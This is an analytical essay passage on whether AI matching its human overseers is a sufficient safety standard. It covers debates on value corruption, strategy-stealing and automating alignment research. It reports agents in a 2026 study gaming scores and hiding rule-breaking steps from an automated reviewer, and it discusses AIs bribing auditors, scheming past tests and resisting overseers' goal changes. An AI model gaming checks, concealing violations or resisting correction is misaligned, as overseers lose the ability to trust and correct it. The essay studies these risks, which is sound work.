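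The builder next proposes using amplification or debate to improve people's understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that this produces honest and capable assistants. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than it takes to explain it. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Overseers with a similar computing budget would then know less than the system they were judging. They would be better informed than before but still have blind spots, and a reporter could imitate them, blind spots included. Christiano and colleagues therefore believe that amplification and debate don't solve this problem, even if developers overcome every other objection to them.

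They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the predictor's late results, to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator seems to need the finished footage, whereas the direct translator can use facts that the predictor worked out earlier. The breaker imagined a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, a bad reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the theft will happen. None of the strategies they tried worked in the worst case, though they thought some made it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

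The rule is strict only about facts that people already have the concepts to ask about. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced him. Christiano and colleagues would let an AI attribute his choice to chance, since people have no better explanation for such choices. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and machines that have replaced part of Bob's brain make him say "Paris". The AI may not say that he answered correctly because he learned it at school, since people understand that claim and it is false.

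Christiano and colleagues also leave subtle manipulation outside the rule, and hope to deal with it separately by methods like the comparison of advertisements. They accept, too, that people's judgement may go wrong over time. In one of their proposals, a person chooses which future version of themselves to trust with later decisions, that version chooses another, and so on. Small errors could accumulate along the chain. But people already take this risk when they make choices that affect who they will become, and Christiano and colleagues consider the question "basically the same as without AI". That argument relies on the overseer standard, and it holds only if AI doesn't make the errors more frequent or harder to correct. They recognise part of this problem, and suggest that AI should keep people in conditions like those they are adapted to, or introduce changes slowly.

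## Judging whether matching the overseer is enough

A scheme could produce an AI as trustworthy as its overseers and still leave people worse off, because the overseers might not cope with the situations that powerful AI creates. Wei Dai has pressed this objection since 2018. Christiano and Rohin Shah largely accept that the danger is real, but they disagree with Dai about how serious it is and whether the people who design trustworthy AI have to solve it.

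### People as a system tested on familiar inputs

Christiano's induction starts by assuming a benign human, and Dai thinks researchers have not justified that assumption. He compares a human to a badly designed AI with tangled code that nobody understands, many security holes, and uncertainty about its own ultimate values. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed some tests on a very narrow range of inputs. An engineer wouldn't let such a system approve the plans of a much more powerful one.

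Dai now suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and often judge badly in the situations around it. He used to think of human misjudgement as something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning changed his mind.

AI could push people out of that region even if every system meant well. Dai calls this the unintentional corruption of human values in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. An AI might change people's circumstances faster than their judgement can adjust, or offer them something as irresistible as a much stronger version of social media. While looking for ways to improve the world by people's own standards, it might in effect be searching for the cases they misjudge. If they asked it for help with ethics, it might sincerely offer a wrong but extremely persuasive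 argument. People could also use AI to corrupt each other's values on purpose, since an AI aligned with Alice won't stop her from using it to manipulate Bob.

Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but asked what the comparison with machine learning adds to that familiar fact. He thought the details of the problem and the available remedies were quite different for people. Shah replied that an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to the ones it learned from, whereas people's explicit reasoning has worked in environments far from the one in which they evolved. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go horribly wrong in strange environments, but thought people reasoning carefully should often notice when something was off.

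Dai accepted that gut feeling and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He gave Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of successful attacks on this safeguard by people with only human powers of persuasion.

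How far good judgement extends is an empirical question, and the evidence for both views is indirect. People's success in unfamiliar environments shows that reasoning can work well far outside familiar situations when nobody is trying to defeat it, while cults show that it can fail under deliberate manipulation. Neither shows how well reasoning would hold up if an AI that was trying to help happened to find a bad argument that everyone believed.

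### Instinct or reflection

If people's values are fragile, they need to know which part of their judgement to trust. Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter called cousin_it took the opposite view, that reflection is the dangerous part and low-level instincts keep it in check. Someone may have a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and the gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong may be all that stops them.

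Dai answered with a case for which people have no practiced instincts. Suppose a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or ever intends to resume it? Does it matter whether identical creatures live in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy? Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because if shutting it down is permissible, the player may be wasting resources that could have created more value.

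Another commenter tried to settle these questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience. Under this principle, the player may shut the game down after saving it, as long as there is a chance of resuming it, and may delete spare copies if something else needs the resources. Dai then imagined two isolated computers with one creature in each, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. That creature has never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing when the other computer is destroyed, and the principle seems to permit the destruction. The principle also does not account for whether the creatures are suffering.

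So a principle that sounded reasonable gave an ugly answer in the next case, which supports cousin_it's view. But people also noticed that the answer was ugly, and instinct hadn't answered the original questions. Dai later said that instinct and reflection should act as safety checks for each other. That seems right, but an overseer would still need to know what to do when they conflict. The factual part of the dispute is which of them goes wrong more often in unfamiliar cases, but counting the errors requires some view of the right answers, which is a matter of values.

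### Whether it is a separate problem

Defenders of the overseer standard don't claim that a well-motivated AI guarantees a good future. Christiano said in his 2021 interview with AXRP that he thought about alignment most often, but that AI could go badly in other ways. He treats value corruption separately because he sees it as a different problem that probably needs different methods. People who separate value corruption from alignment can disagree about how much each matters, and can work on either without first solving the other. A target that includes working out what is truly good also includes much of moral philosophy, which people have not settled in thousands of years.

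Shah added that value corruption is a product of progress in general. A technology that made people smarter would raise the same problem, and he took this as weak evidence that the solution would come from outside AI. Dai thought such a technology would speed up philosophy and engineering about equally. He feared that AI would speed up engineering far more, leaving people with new powers before they knew how to use them. Shah agreed with that contrast but kept his conclusion, and Dai could not see why it followed.

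Suppose that nobody has invented nuclear weapons, and somebody builds an aligned AI that is superb at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Each copy faithfully serves the nation that has it. Everyone would prefer a world without the weapons, but the AI makes them much easier to develop and helps only slightly with the diplomacy that might control them. The world becomes more dangerous even if each copy is exactly as trustworthy as its overseers.

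Dai thinks AI researchers have both an opportunity and an obligation here. They might design AIs that help people reflect, or eventually transfer power from people who are probably unsafe to systems designed from the start to be safe. If their products make a problem worse, they have some responsibility to solve it, whether through technical work, coordinating with each other, persuading governments or paying others to work on it. He would leave out problems that AI doesn't make worse and that AI design can't help solve. Shah accepted the point about responsibility but did not take it as a reason to change his own work.

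Dai also objected that if "alignment" names the narrow problem and everybody calls alignment urgent, the other problems sound less urgent without anyone having argued that they are. Christiano conceded this, and said he shouldn't have written, when defining alignment, that the problems he left out were much less urgent. He thought it was bad to use a definition to rank research priorities, and he didn't think alignment was obviously the top priority. He still wanted a word for the narrow problem, and suggested "beneficial AI" as a name for the broad one.

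The separation is a reasonable way to organise research, though whether it helps is a practical question. A chemist who makes a safe battery has not failed because somebody else designs a dangerous car. But people also use the overseer standard to argue that a system is safe to deploy, and in that case the separation doesn't answer Dai's objection. A problem that belongs to another field can still ruin the outcome, so a developer who relies on this defence has to say who is solving that problem and whether they will finish in time.

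### How much value could be lost

Christiano wanted an argument for the size of the risk as well as its existence. He set out what it would need, starting with the claim that the values people pursue are very sensitive to their environment. History suggests that these values vary a good deal. Christiano named three reasons why this variation might be a loss, though it isn't necessarily one.

- People may care mainly about their own particular values, so that even the ordinary drift of history is bad by their lights.
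- Values may have become robust to the kinds of change that occur in nature, and be much less robust to new kinds.
- People may have reason to accept ordinary drift because they have benefited from it themselves, as the heirs of earlier generations whose values changed, but no such reason to accept new kinds of drift.

The change would also have to be fast. Christiano considered whether the shift within one generation might halve the value of the future. At that rate, four generations would leave about 6 per cent of that value. He meant generations in subjective time, so if people lived as fast-running computer emulations, four generations could pass in a few calendar years.

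How sensitive values are and how quickly they change are factual questions that historians and psychologists could study, but whether a change is a corruption or an improvement is not. Someone who thinks the abolition of slavery brought people closer to a moral truth will want some kinds of change to continue, while someone who thinks present values have no special standing may see little to protect. Christiano disliked the word "corruption" partly because it suggests a clear line that nobody can draw, and because listeners tend to hear it as a demand that values never change.

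Christiano and Dai also disagreed about where effort would do the most good. Christiano had estimated that work on value corruption was about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. He stressed that this was not an estimate of the value at risk. Dai referred to a figure of 2 per cent for the loss, and wasn't sure whether Christiano meant the whole loss or only the part that research could prevent. Christiano thought that if few people care how their values change, research on the subject is worth less and advocacy may be worth more. Dai thought this indifference made research more valuable, because a few AI designers could then have a large influence on everyone else, and those few are much easier to persuade than all their users.

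### Deliberating later

The most hopeful reply is that a well-motivated AI would let people put off the hard questions. It would help them clarify what they value, and it would avoid drastic steps until they had. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get such an AI to see the need for this. Like Christiano, he expects that people who want to solve these questions, and who no longer have to worry about food, shelter or disease, will make progress given enough time.

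This hope depends heavily on the people in charge. Shah was very pessimistic about an AI helping with philosophy if its operators didn't think philosophy needed solving, because an AI that learns what they want would learn that too. He therefore saw the problem as one of persuading people, and favoured public discussion of what humanity should do after it has powerful AI. Dai objected that if people can coordinate to hold back from dangerous technology until they understand their values, they could also coordinate to hold back AI until somebody has solved alignment. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, and that people find it easier to accept rules about things they don't yet have.

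Dai also questioned whether an AI could follow the instruction "avoid irreversible, high-impact actions" before it knew people's values. Every action has some permanent effect, so an action can only be called reversible if its effect on what matters can be undone. If preventing suffering is all that matters, for example, and spreading life through space would multiply suffering, then every day spent on anything other than preventing space travel is a high-impact choice with some permanent effects.

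Shah said he meant something more ordinary, that an AI should not do things that would strike people as crazy, and should roughly preserve the status quo. Most employees know which decisions to take to their manager, and he thought an AI could learn this too. That prediction is plausible, but his standard replaces a neutral principle with a preference for the status quo. That preference is itself a value judgement, and someone who thinks the present is full of avoidable suffering may reject it.

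An AI that defers to people must also ask them questions, and Dai thought that some of these could do harm. A powerful AI would have to break a decision into small queries that the human can answer safely, then work out what the human would have said about the whole. If it did this badly, it could corrupt the human or draw the wrong conclusion. Shah suggested gradually giving the AI more responsibility and having people answer cautiously, with long deliberation before anything important. He also pointed out that a question that could corrupt someone would do so if they thought of it themselves. That is true of a single question, but frequency matters too, as it does in the test for inherited failures. A person left alone might meet one such question in a lifetime, while an AI in a fast-moving world might need to ask thousands of questions a week.

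Dai proposed a remedy that doesn't rely on the human staying uncorrupted. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what idealised people would conclude in a safe environment. The AI would learn from real people only because they are good evidence of those conclusions. If the real people later went wrong, the AI could notice that their wishes no longer matched the idealised ones and stop following the real people's wishes.

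A serious drawback is that such an AI would have to resist real people who tried to change its goal, including those who had spotted a mistake in how it imagined the idealised people. Dai's scheme protects against corrupt overseers but gives up the protection that corrigibility provides against a faulty AI. Whether it is better than corrigibility depends partly on whether corrupt overseers or faulty AIs are more likely, and nobody has measured how likely either is.

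### What the defence assumes about ethics

Christiano described value change in terms of people's preferences about how their values evolve, which an AI should respect. Dai thought Christiano was implicitly taking a side between moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, and anti-realists, who deny it. Most mathematicians want their beliefs about numbers to be true, and their preferences about how those beliefs evolve are guesses about how to reach the truth. If ethics is similar, people could follow their preferred process perfectly and still arrive at the wrong values. An anti-realist can at least say that whatever values emerge are the people's own.

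In Dai's example, a user says, "I want to figure out my true values by doing X. Please help me." If anti-realism is correct, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to do X. If realism is correct, it might also be able to tell that X leads people away from the truth and warn the user.

Christiano didn't think the difference would affect how anyone should build an AI. By "what the user wants" he meant an idealised version of the user's wishes, which might include wanting to converge on the moral truth if there is one. An AI that helped someone in this sense would mention a crucial consideration they had overlooked. He even suspected that moral realism made the problem easier, because a fixed truth gives people something to correct their errors against.

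This answers much of Dai's complaint but makes the defence harder to check. Although a developer can ask a user what they want today, nobody can find out what the user would want after ideal reflection, and people who disagree about ethics will disagree about what counts as reflecting well.

### Whether AI can help with philosophy

Dai set out a broader version of his worry in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He could see only five ways for the long-term future to go well if that depends on answering hard philosophical questions correctly.

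1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or runs simulations of people who do it.
4. Everybody agrees to stop technological progress before humanity settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
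5. AIs stay corrigible to their users, enough users care about philosophy, and the AIs keep those users safe until they find the answers.

Dai thought that something was likely to go wrong on each path. HCH would be an example of the third, since it is a very large group of simulated people. Shah was most optimistic about the fifth, but he admitted he had no good arguments for this and removed the remark from a newsletter he was writing.

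A critic objected that listing every route one can think of is an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that when people work on a problem for some time and find every plausible approach difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Another commenter suggested that answering the questions well enough for a *pretty good* future might be quite easy, even if an optimal one is out of reach. Dai thought there was a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. The disagreement is partly about values, because someone content with a future of happy human descendants needs to solve fewer philosophical problems than someone who counts every missed opportunity in the universe as a loss.

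The factual question is whether AI will be as useful in philosophy as in science. Dai thinks not, because philosophy has no equivalent of the experiments that correct scientific mistakes and let developers push a system hard without it going far wrong. Shah pointed out that experiments produce little data, while a lot of philosophical writing is freely available. He expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, because developers would produce it by a process somewhat like the one that produced people. Dai answered that nobody knows why humans can do philosophy, so relying on AI to acquire the ability in the same unexplained way is risky. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position.

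Researchers could in principle test this by comparing AI's progress in the two fields. But to score the philosophy, they would need to know which answers are right. If they scored it by human approval instead, a system that was good at philosophy might get the same marks as one that was good at persuading philosophers.

Later contributions have mostly sharpened the same disagreement. One participant agreed that these problems are very important but considered them close to intractable today, and was more optimistic than Dai about waiting for clever AIs to help. On this view, an aligned AI will probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical opinions of its own to act on. Another participant found this unsatisfying because corrigibility only shifts the need for trustworthiness to whoever decides what the AI does.

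Other writers have proposed training AIs specifically to reason about difficult, high-stakes philosophical questions. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* gives a reason to doubt that such training would fit easily with the overseer standard. Philosophers don't agree on what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it. An AI with that uncertainty might give some weight to the possibility that what is right doesn't depend on what its overseers want, and would then have some reason not to do what they want. The essay presents this as a recent realisation and leaves open how much it should change anyone's mind. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with questions about the long-run future, and whether AI's wisdom is bound to lag behind its skill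 at coding and science.

### Holding one's own against rivals

Even overseers with excellent values could lose out if other people deploy unscrupulous AIs. Meeting the overseer standard doesn't prevent this, because an AI can be benign and still lose a conflict. Christiano hoped that people with aligned AI could use whatever methods worked for their rivals.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) sets out the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. This loosely applies a proof from game theory about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both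 players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The comparison is only approximate, since people and AIs don't want the same things. Unaligned AIs may care more about the distant future and spend less on the present. Christiano thought this would give them a one-time advantage without changing what happened afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that people control 80 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AIs control 20 per cent. If people spend half of theirs on present needs, they have 40 units left for shaping the future, and the AIs have 20. The AIs' share of long-run influence is then a third instead of a fifth, and it stays there if strategy-stealing works from then on. Dai objected that this could still be an enormous loss, because people might wish on reflection that they had cared more about the future from the start.

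He saw a deeper conflict between corrigibility and competitiveness. A corrigible AI respects its user's wishes, including the mistaken ones. An AI that fully understood the user's real goals would plan around those mistakes, and so would a rival with goals of its own. People also can't copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand.

Christiano replied that the AI would not be limited to instructions like "start a car company" but would serve wishes more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai suspected an equivocation. In Christiano's earlier writing, the wishes that made an AI safe were small, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, but they seemed much grander when he argued that the AI could compete.

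Christiano answered that those earlier descriptions applied to distillation, where the new model doesn't have to outperform its overseer. The AI that developers deploy would learn from a much smarter amplified system, which would know everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are valuable. The deployed AI would act on the preferences about the near future that its user would have on reflection, which would include keeping control and not falling behind.

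Another participant, Issa Rice, found at least six meanings of "short-term preferences" in the discussion. Rice thought one difficulty remained, which was that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that follows the preferences a user would have after reflection may make the user unhappy now. Christiano said he meant the user's actual preferences, according to which the user would rather have this AI than any other. He considered reflection the best available way to capture those preferences, though it could fail.

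His reply removes the contradiction but changes the comparison. The argument for safety is most convincing when the overseer is a real person whose ordinary requests the AI carries out, but the argument for competitiveness needs an overseer who understands as much as the rival AIs do. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to show that the amplified overseer still wants what the real person wants, which is a factual claim about whether each step of amplification works.

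Christiano worried that people might still give up this advantage by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and granted that this failure probably belonged in his essay. Shah hoped that competitive aligned AIs would also defend their users against manipulation by AIs of similar ability, but recognised that attack might be much easier than defence. Dai would accept strategy-stealing as a research goal only if achieving it would secure most of what people really want and wasn't too hard. Otherwise, he thought it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to try to get the world's governments to prevent them together.

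## Applying the standard when AI takes over safety research

Developers now have to decide when AI systems may do alignment research in place of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an automated researcher to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the improved model came close to the released model's alignment scores, though the team measured just ten kinds of fault. When AI takes over this work, it replaces the overseers themselves, so the overseer standard becomes roughly whether the AI would do the job at least as safely as the people who do it now.

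### The case for replacing the developers

In 2025 an AI safety researcher whose stated goal was to put themselves out of a job proposed a way for developers to justify replacing human safety researchers with AI. The proposal concerns the point at which AI agents do most of a company's software research and human oversight no longer affects safety much. A company can reach that point without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, the person approving their work can't know whether the agents are fabricating safety results.

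The proposal compares entrusting a defined piece of work to the AI, such as building its own successor, with continuing that work under human oversight. To simplify the comparison, the proposer imagines that the AI company keeps its structure and replaces each person with an AI agent. Keeping people has its own risks, since they leak secrets, make mistakes, stop responding to alarms and might collude with a misaligned system. Handing over the work is safer if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every respect that matters to the work.

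Developers can check capability much as employers check applicants, by talking to the agents and giving them short pieces of real work. A new model has no track record, but developers could leave a year of safety research out of its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. The proposer expected checking capability to be fairly straightforward.

Trust is harder to establish. In the proposal, agents are trustworthy if they are about as safe as they appeared in testing. Developers would combine four arguments to show that agents meet this condition.

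1. The agents behave at least as safely as human staff in tests that resemble the work, and they aren't faking, so they will probably behave the same way on the job.
2. The agents check one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do harm.
3. Under human supervision, AI researchers have already done the equivalent of years of work on whether to hand over, and more human work would hardly change the answer.
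4. The agents have reasons to behave that are comparable to an employee's, such as a share in the benefits of AI or payment for reporting misconduct.

The proposer admits gaps in all of the arguments. The research may amount to years of human effort, and developers can't easily run a test that long. The first argument therefore relies on an induction like Christiano's, in which agents that start out safe keep testing one another as the work gets harder. The induction requires that the agents' failures coincide no more often than a human overseer's failures would coincide with theirs. Copies of one model seem unlikely to meet this condition because they may all accept the same bad argument.

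The proposer shares Christiano's hope that small errors will correct themselves, but doesn't know whether they will. They point out that AI agents could investigate this as well as human researchers could. That is enough for the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that either group would succeed.

The proposer treats mutual checking as a second layer of defence that agents will eventually outgrow. The third argument depends on records showing that the AI researchers worked honestly throughout. People would read only samples of those records, and they would notice a false result more easily than a promising idea that the agents chose not to pursue.

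The fourth argument is that the same offer can tempt an AI auditor more than a human one. If an AI promised human auditors a share of its future power in return for silence, most would probably refuse. They would risk their jobs and reputations by accepting, they can expect a decent life if people stay in control, and they have no reason to believe the AI would keep its promise. An AI auditor might expect its developers to discard it when the project ends, and it might share the other AI's goals.

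The proposer also agrees that developers should test AI agents much more strictly than they test people, because everyone has far more experience with how people behave than with how AI agents behave. Showing that the agents are "at least as trustworthy as the staff" therefore requires more evidence than the staff had to provide.

### Simulated researchers who work for months

Yudkowsky asked the proposer for a simple reason why people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could trust an AI trained on their judgement. He imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to tell it whether it had any grounds for believing that advanced AI was far off. The foundation could train the AI only on its own material, and its judges always gave prizes to reassuring essays, so the AI would learn to write reassuring essays too.

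The proposer answered with a chain of simulated researchers. Developers would train an AI to simulate Yudkowsky working for three months. Several copies of it would then create and check a simulation that can work for six months, which would help to create one that can work for twelve. Seven doublings from the original three months would reach 32 years. Each step is small, so the simulations would mainly have to check that their successor isn't faking. If a few drift, others that have drifted differently might notice and correct them.

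Yudkowsky did not think anyone could get past the first step. He argued that an AI able to imitate him would be capable enough to reflect on itself and become dangerous. He compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on in steps of 20 up to 140, with the first group supposedly still in charge. The proposer accepted the comparison if "controlling" was changed to "creating". The people at the start couldn't restrain the simulations at the end, and would have to rely on trust being preserved at every step.

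Another commenter argued that several three-month workers can't always do the work of one six-month worker, because some thinking has to happen in sequence, and added that Ought's experiments on dividing up work had failed. The proposer conceded that the scheme was probably inefficient and was mainly an illustration. They instead expected developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them on tasks that are hard to check. Developers would look at whether an agent changes its mind in response to evidence as a reasonable person would.

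This concession weakens the comparison with people. Developers could compare a simulation of Yudkowsky with the real one, at least for the first three months. An agent that learned mainly from checkable tasks has no human counterpart, so its trustworthiness depends on how well its good behaviour carries over to work that nobody can check.

By then the proposer agreed that the main problem was whether the first simulation would be honest. Another participant asked what developers would do if they caught the simulation reasoning deceptively, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide the reasoning. The proposer suggested keeping one detection method out of training to check whether the deception was really gone. Both thought developers would have to constantly suspect their own results, and the participant considered this nearly the whole alignment problem.

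Another commenter pointed out that honesty isn't the only requirement. A kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy may choose disastrous policies without ever having faked kindness. The proposer replied that developers would test for skill separately, and that the agents wouldn't have to settle new moral questions because they would follow instructions. The commenter doubted the second point, because agents that build their own successors will have to settle many such questions.

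### Which people set the bar

An average employee is a low standard for work this important. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, aims for a situation as acceptable as if a group of relatively virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. The AI agents would have to match those researchers while thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies worked for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. Five months at that speed equals about 20 years of human work.

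In an essay, Redwood Research explicitly applies the overseer standard to a common objection. The objection is that safety researchers disagree so much that good judgement in the field must be hard to achieve, and an AI may not achieve it either. Redwood replies that human researchers doing the same work would have the same problem, so the objection favours only plans that don't depend on such researchers, such as enhancing human intelligence. Redwood grants that the absolute risk might still be high.

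The standard makes the decision to hand safety research over to AI depend on the alternatives. If a less careful rival is about to overtake a laboratory, handing over may be better than waiting, even when it is extremely dangerous. The laboratory could then meet the standard mainly because its other options were so bad. Its claim to be "no worse" would be true, but it would be little evidence that the AI was fit for the work.

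In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the bar at AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). If human researchers could have solved the alignment problem alone, they could also solve it with such systems, and probably sooner. He allows that research at this level may never be enough, in which case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

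He would keep people involved after the milestone. They could evaluate the work as it appeared and intervene only when they found a problem, so the research wouldn't have to wait for them. This avoids the proposer's dilemma as long as people can recognise problems.

Carlsmith also explains why equally good work may not deserve equal trust. A manager reviewing an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss a deliberately hidden bug. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding bugs. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so the same review of the same code provides less assurance.

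How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research where a clear measurement shows whether something improved, and fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science. He is more worried about conceptual questions that people can settle only by thinking about them, because people have a poor record of agreeing on the answers. Evidence that AI equals human researchers at work with clear measurements therefore doesn't show that developers can trust it with conceptual questions.

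### What one 2026 study measured

The study by Chen and colleagues falls into the easiest category. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and answering confidently when unsure. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model and received scores. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The rules forbade using test data or copying behaviour from a stronger model, and an automated reviewer read the agents' code before each run.

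For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The team collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction.

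Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. Each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could keep revising. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. The team concluded that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find, which would keep people as the overseers.

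The team also monitored the agents' conduct and excluded 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 trajectories (records of what an agent did), or about 38, for cheating. The cases were mostly of three kinds, and a human employee might well have behaved differently in each.

Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. Some human researchers would probably do the same under pressure. Other agents built training data designed to imitate the test. A person might do that too, perhaps believing it to be legitimate preparation. The remaining agents hid a step that broke the rules so that their method would pass review. Some people also falsify their methods, but an employee who does so risks being fired, and most employers would stop trusting anyone they caught.

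Nobody knows whether human staff would have had a cheating rate above or below 2.4 per cent. The human participants supplied an idea and had no score to improve, so they had little reason to cheat. The 2.4 per cent also counts only the cheating that the monitoring found.

Agents can fail this comparison without being schemers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan in which developers build agents for experimental alignment work and confirm that they aren't scheming. It defines a scheming agent as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so an agent can misbehave in isolated cases, such as by gaming a score, without meeting that definition. An agent that breaks one rule and hides it could therefore pass the check, though a laboratory would have good reason to remove a human researcher from safety work for doing the same.

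As in the test for inherited failures, the amount of work matters as well as the rate. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 2.4 per cent would mean 240 incidents daily. It would take about 5,000 equally dishonest people, each doing two four-hour tasks a day, to cause as many, and most safety teams are far smaller.

### What a fair test against human staff would need

A fair test would give people the same assignment, rules and tools as the agents, show them the same scores, and let them revise their methods for just as long. In the study, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, and the human researchers cost $150 an hour. At that rate, it would cost $360,000 to match five agents on each of ten faults with fifty people working 48 hours each.

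The temptations have to match too. Both groups need real opportunities to gain by cheating, and they should be equally aware that somebody may be watching. The people should also keep their ordinary reasons to be honest, including their reputations and the prospect of future work, because those reasons are part of what makes an employee trustworthy. A test with anonymous volunteers who had nothing to lose would make the agents look better than they are.

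Monitoring AI agents and people equally may still catch different shares of their cheating, because an agent's every action can be logged, while a person can plan a shortcut without writing anything down. Suppose the monitors catch 80 per cent of the agents' cheating and 20 per cent of the people's. If they report rates of 2.4 per cent for the agents and 1 per cent for the people, the true rates are 3 and 5 per cent, so the people cheat more often. Researchers could estimate the shares by planting known violations in both sets of records and counting how many the monitors find.

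Telling similar rates apart takes a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.4 per cent from a rate of 1.2 per cent, a study would need roughly 1,900 tasks from each group. If each task took a person four hours, the human group's tasks would cost about $1.15 million.

Rare failures, which include the ones that matter most, are even harder to study. The table shows how many tasks a group would have to complete without failure for evaluators to be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate was below a given level. It assumes independent four-hour tasks, a working year of 2,000 hours, and agents that complete 10,000 tasks a day.

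| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks with no failure | Time for human staff | Time for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 months of one person's work | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 years | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6,000 years | 300 days |

Developers could measure the agents' rare failures but could hardly ever measure the staff's in the same way. For the most serious misconduct, such as sabotage, the human baseline would have to come from employers' records, which include only the cases somebody discovered. A low human figure may reflect poor detection, so evaluators who used it would be holding the agents to a stricter standard than people are known to meet.

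The 1,601 trajectories in the 2026 study also provide less evidence than 1,601 independent tests would, because the agents all ran on one model and read one another's results. The same number of tasks done by different people would be much closer to independent. A test should therefore include several models and look for failures that many copies of a model make in the same situation.

The tasks would also have to resemble the job the agents will eventually do. Redwood Research suggests trial runs a fifth as long as the intended work, which could still represent years of human effort. It also suggests using problems whose answers are known but absent from the agents' training data, such as past results in string theory or research that safety organisations never published. For long conceptual projects, though, checking the work may take people almost as long as doing it. Evaluators in a hurry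 would have to judge the work by whether it seemed convincing, and the same problem makes it difficult to score AI's progress in philosophy.

The essay assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by some other method, because agents trying to mislead their testers could probably pass the tests. Testing more people wouldn't show developers how likely scheming is. A dishonest employee can also behave well during a trial, but a company that hires a hundred people doesn't expect them all to stop behaving well at the same moment, as a hundred copies of one model might.
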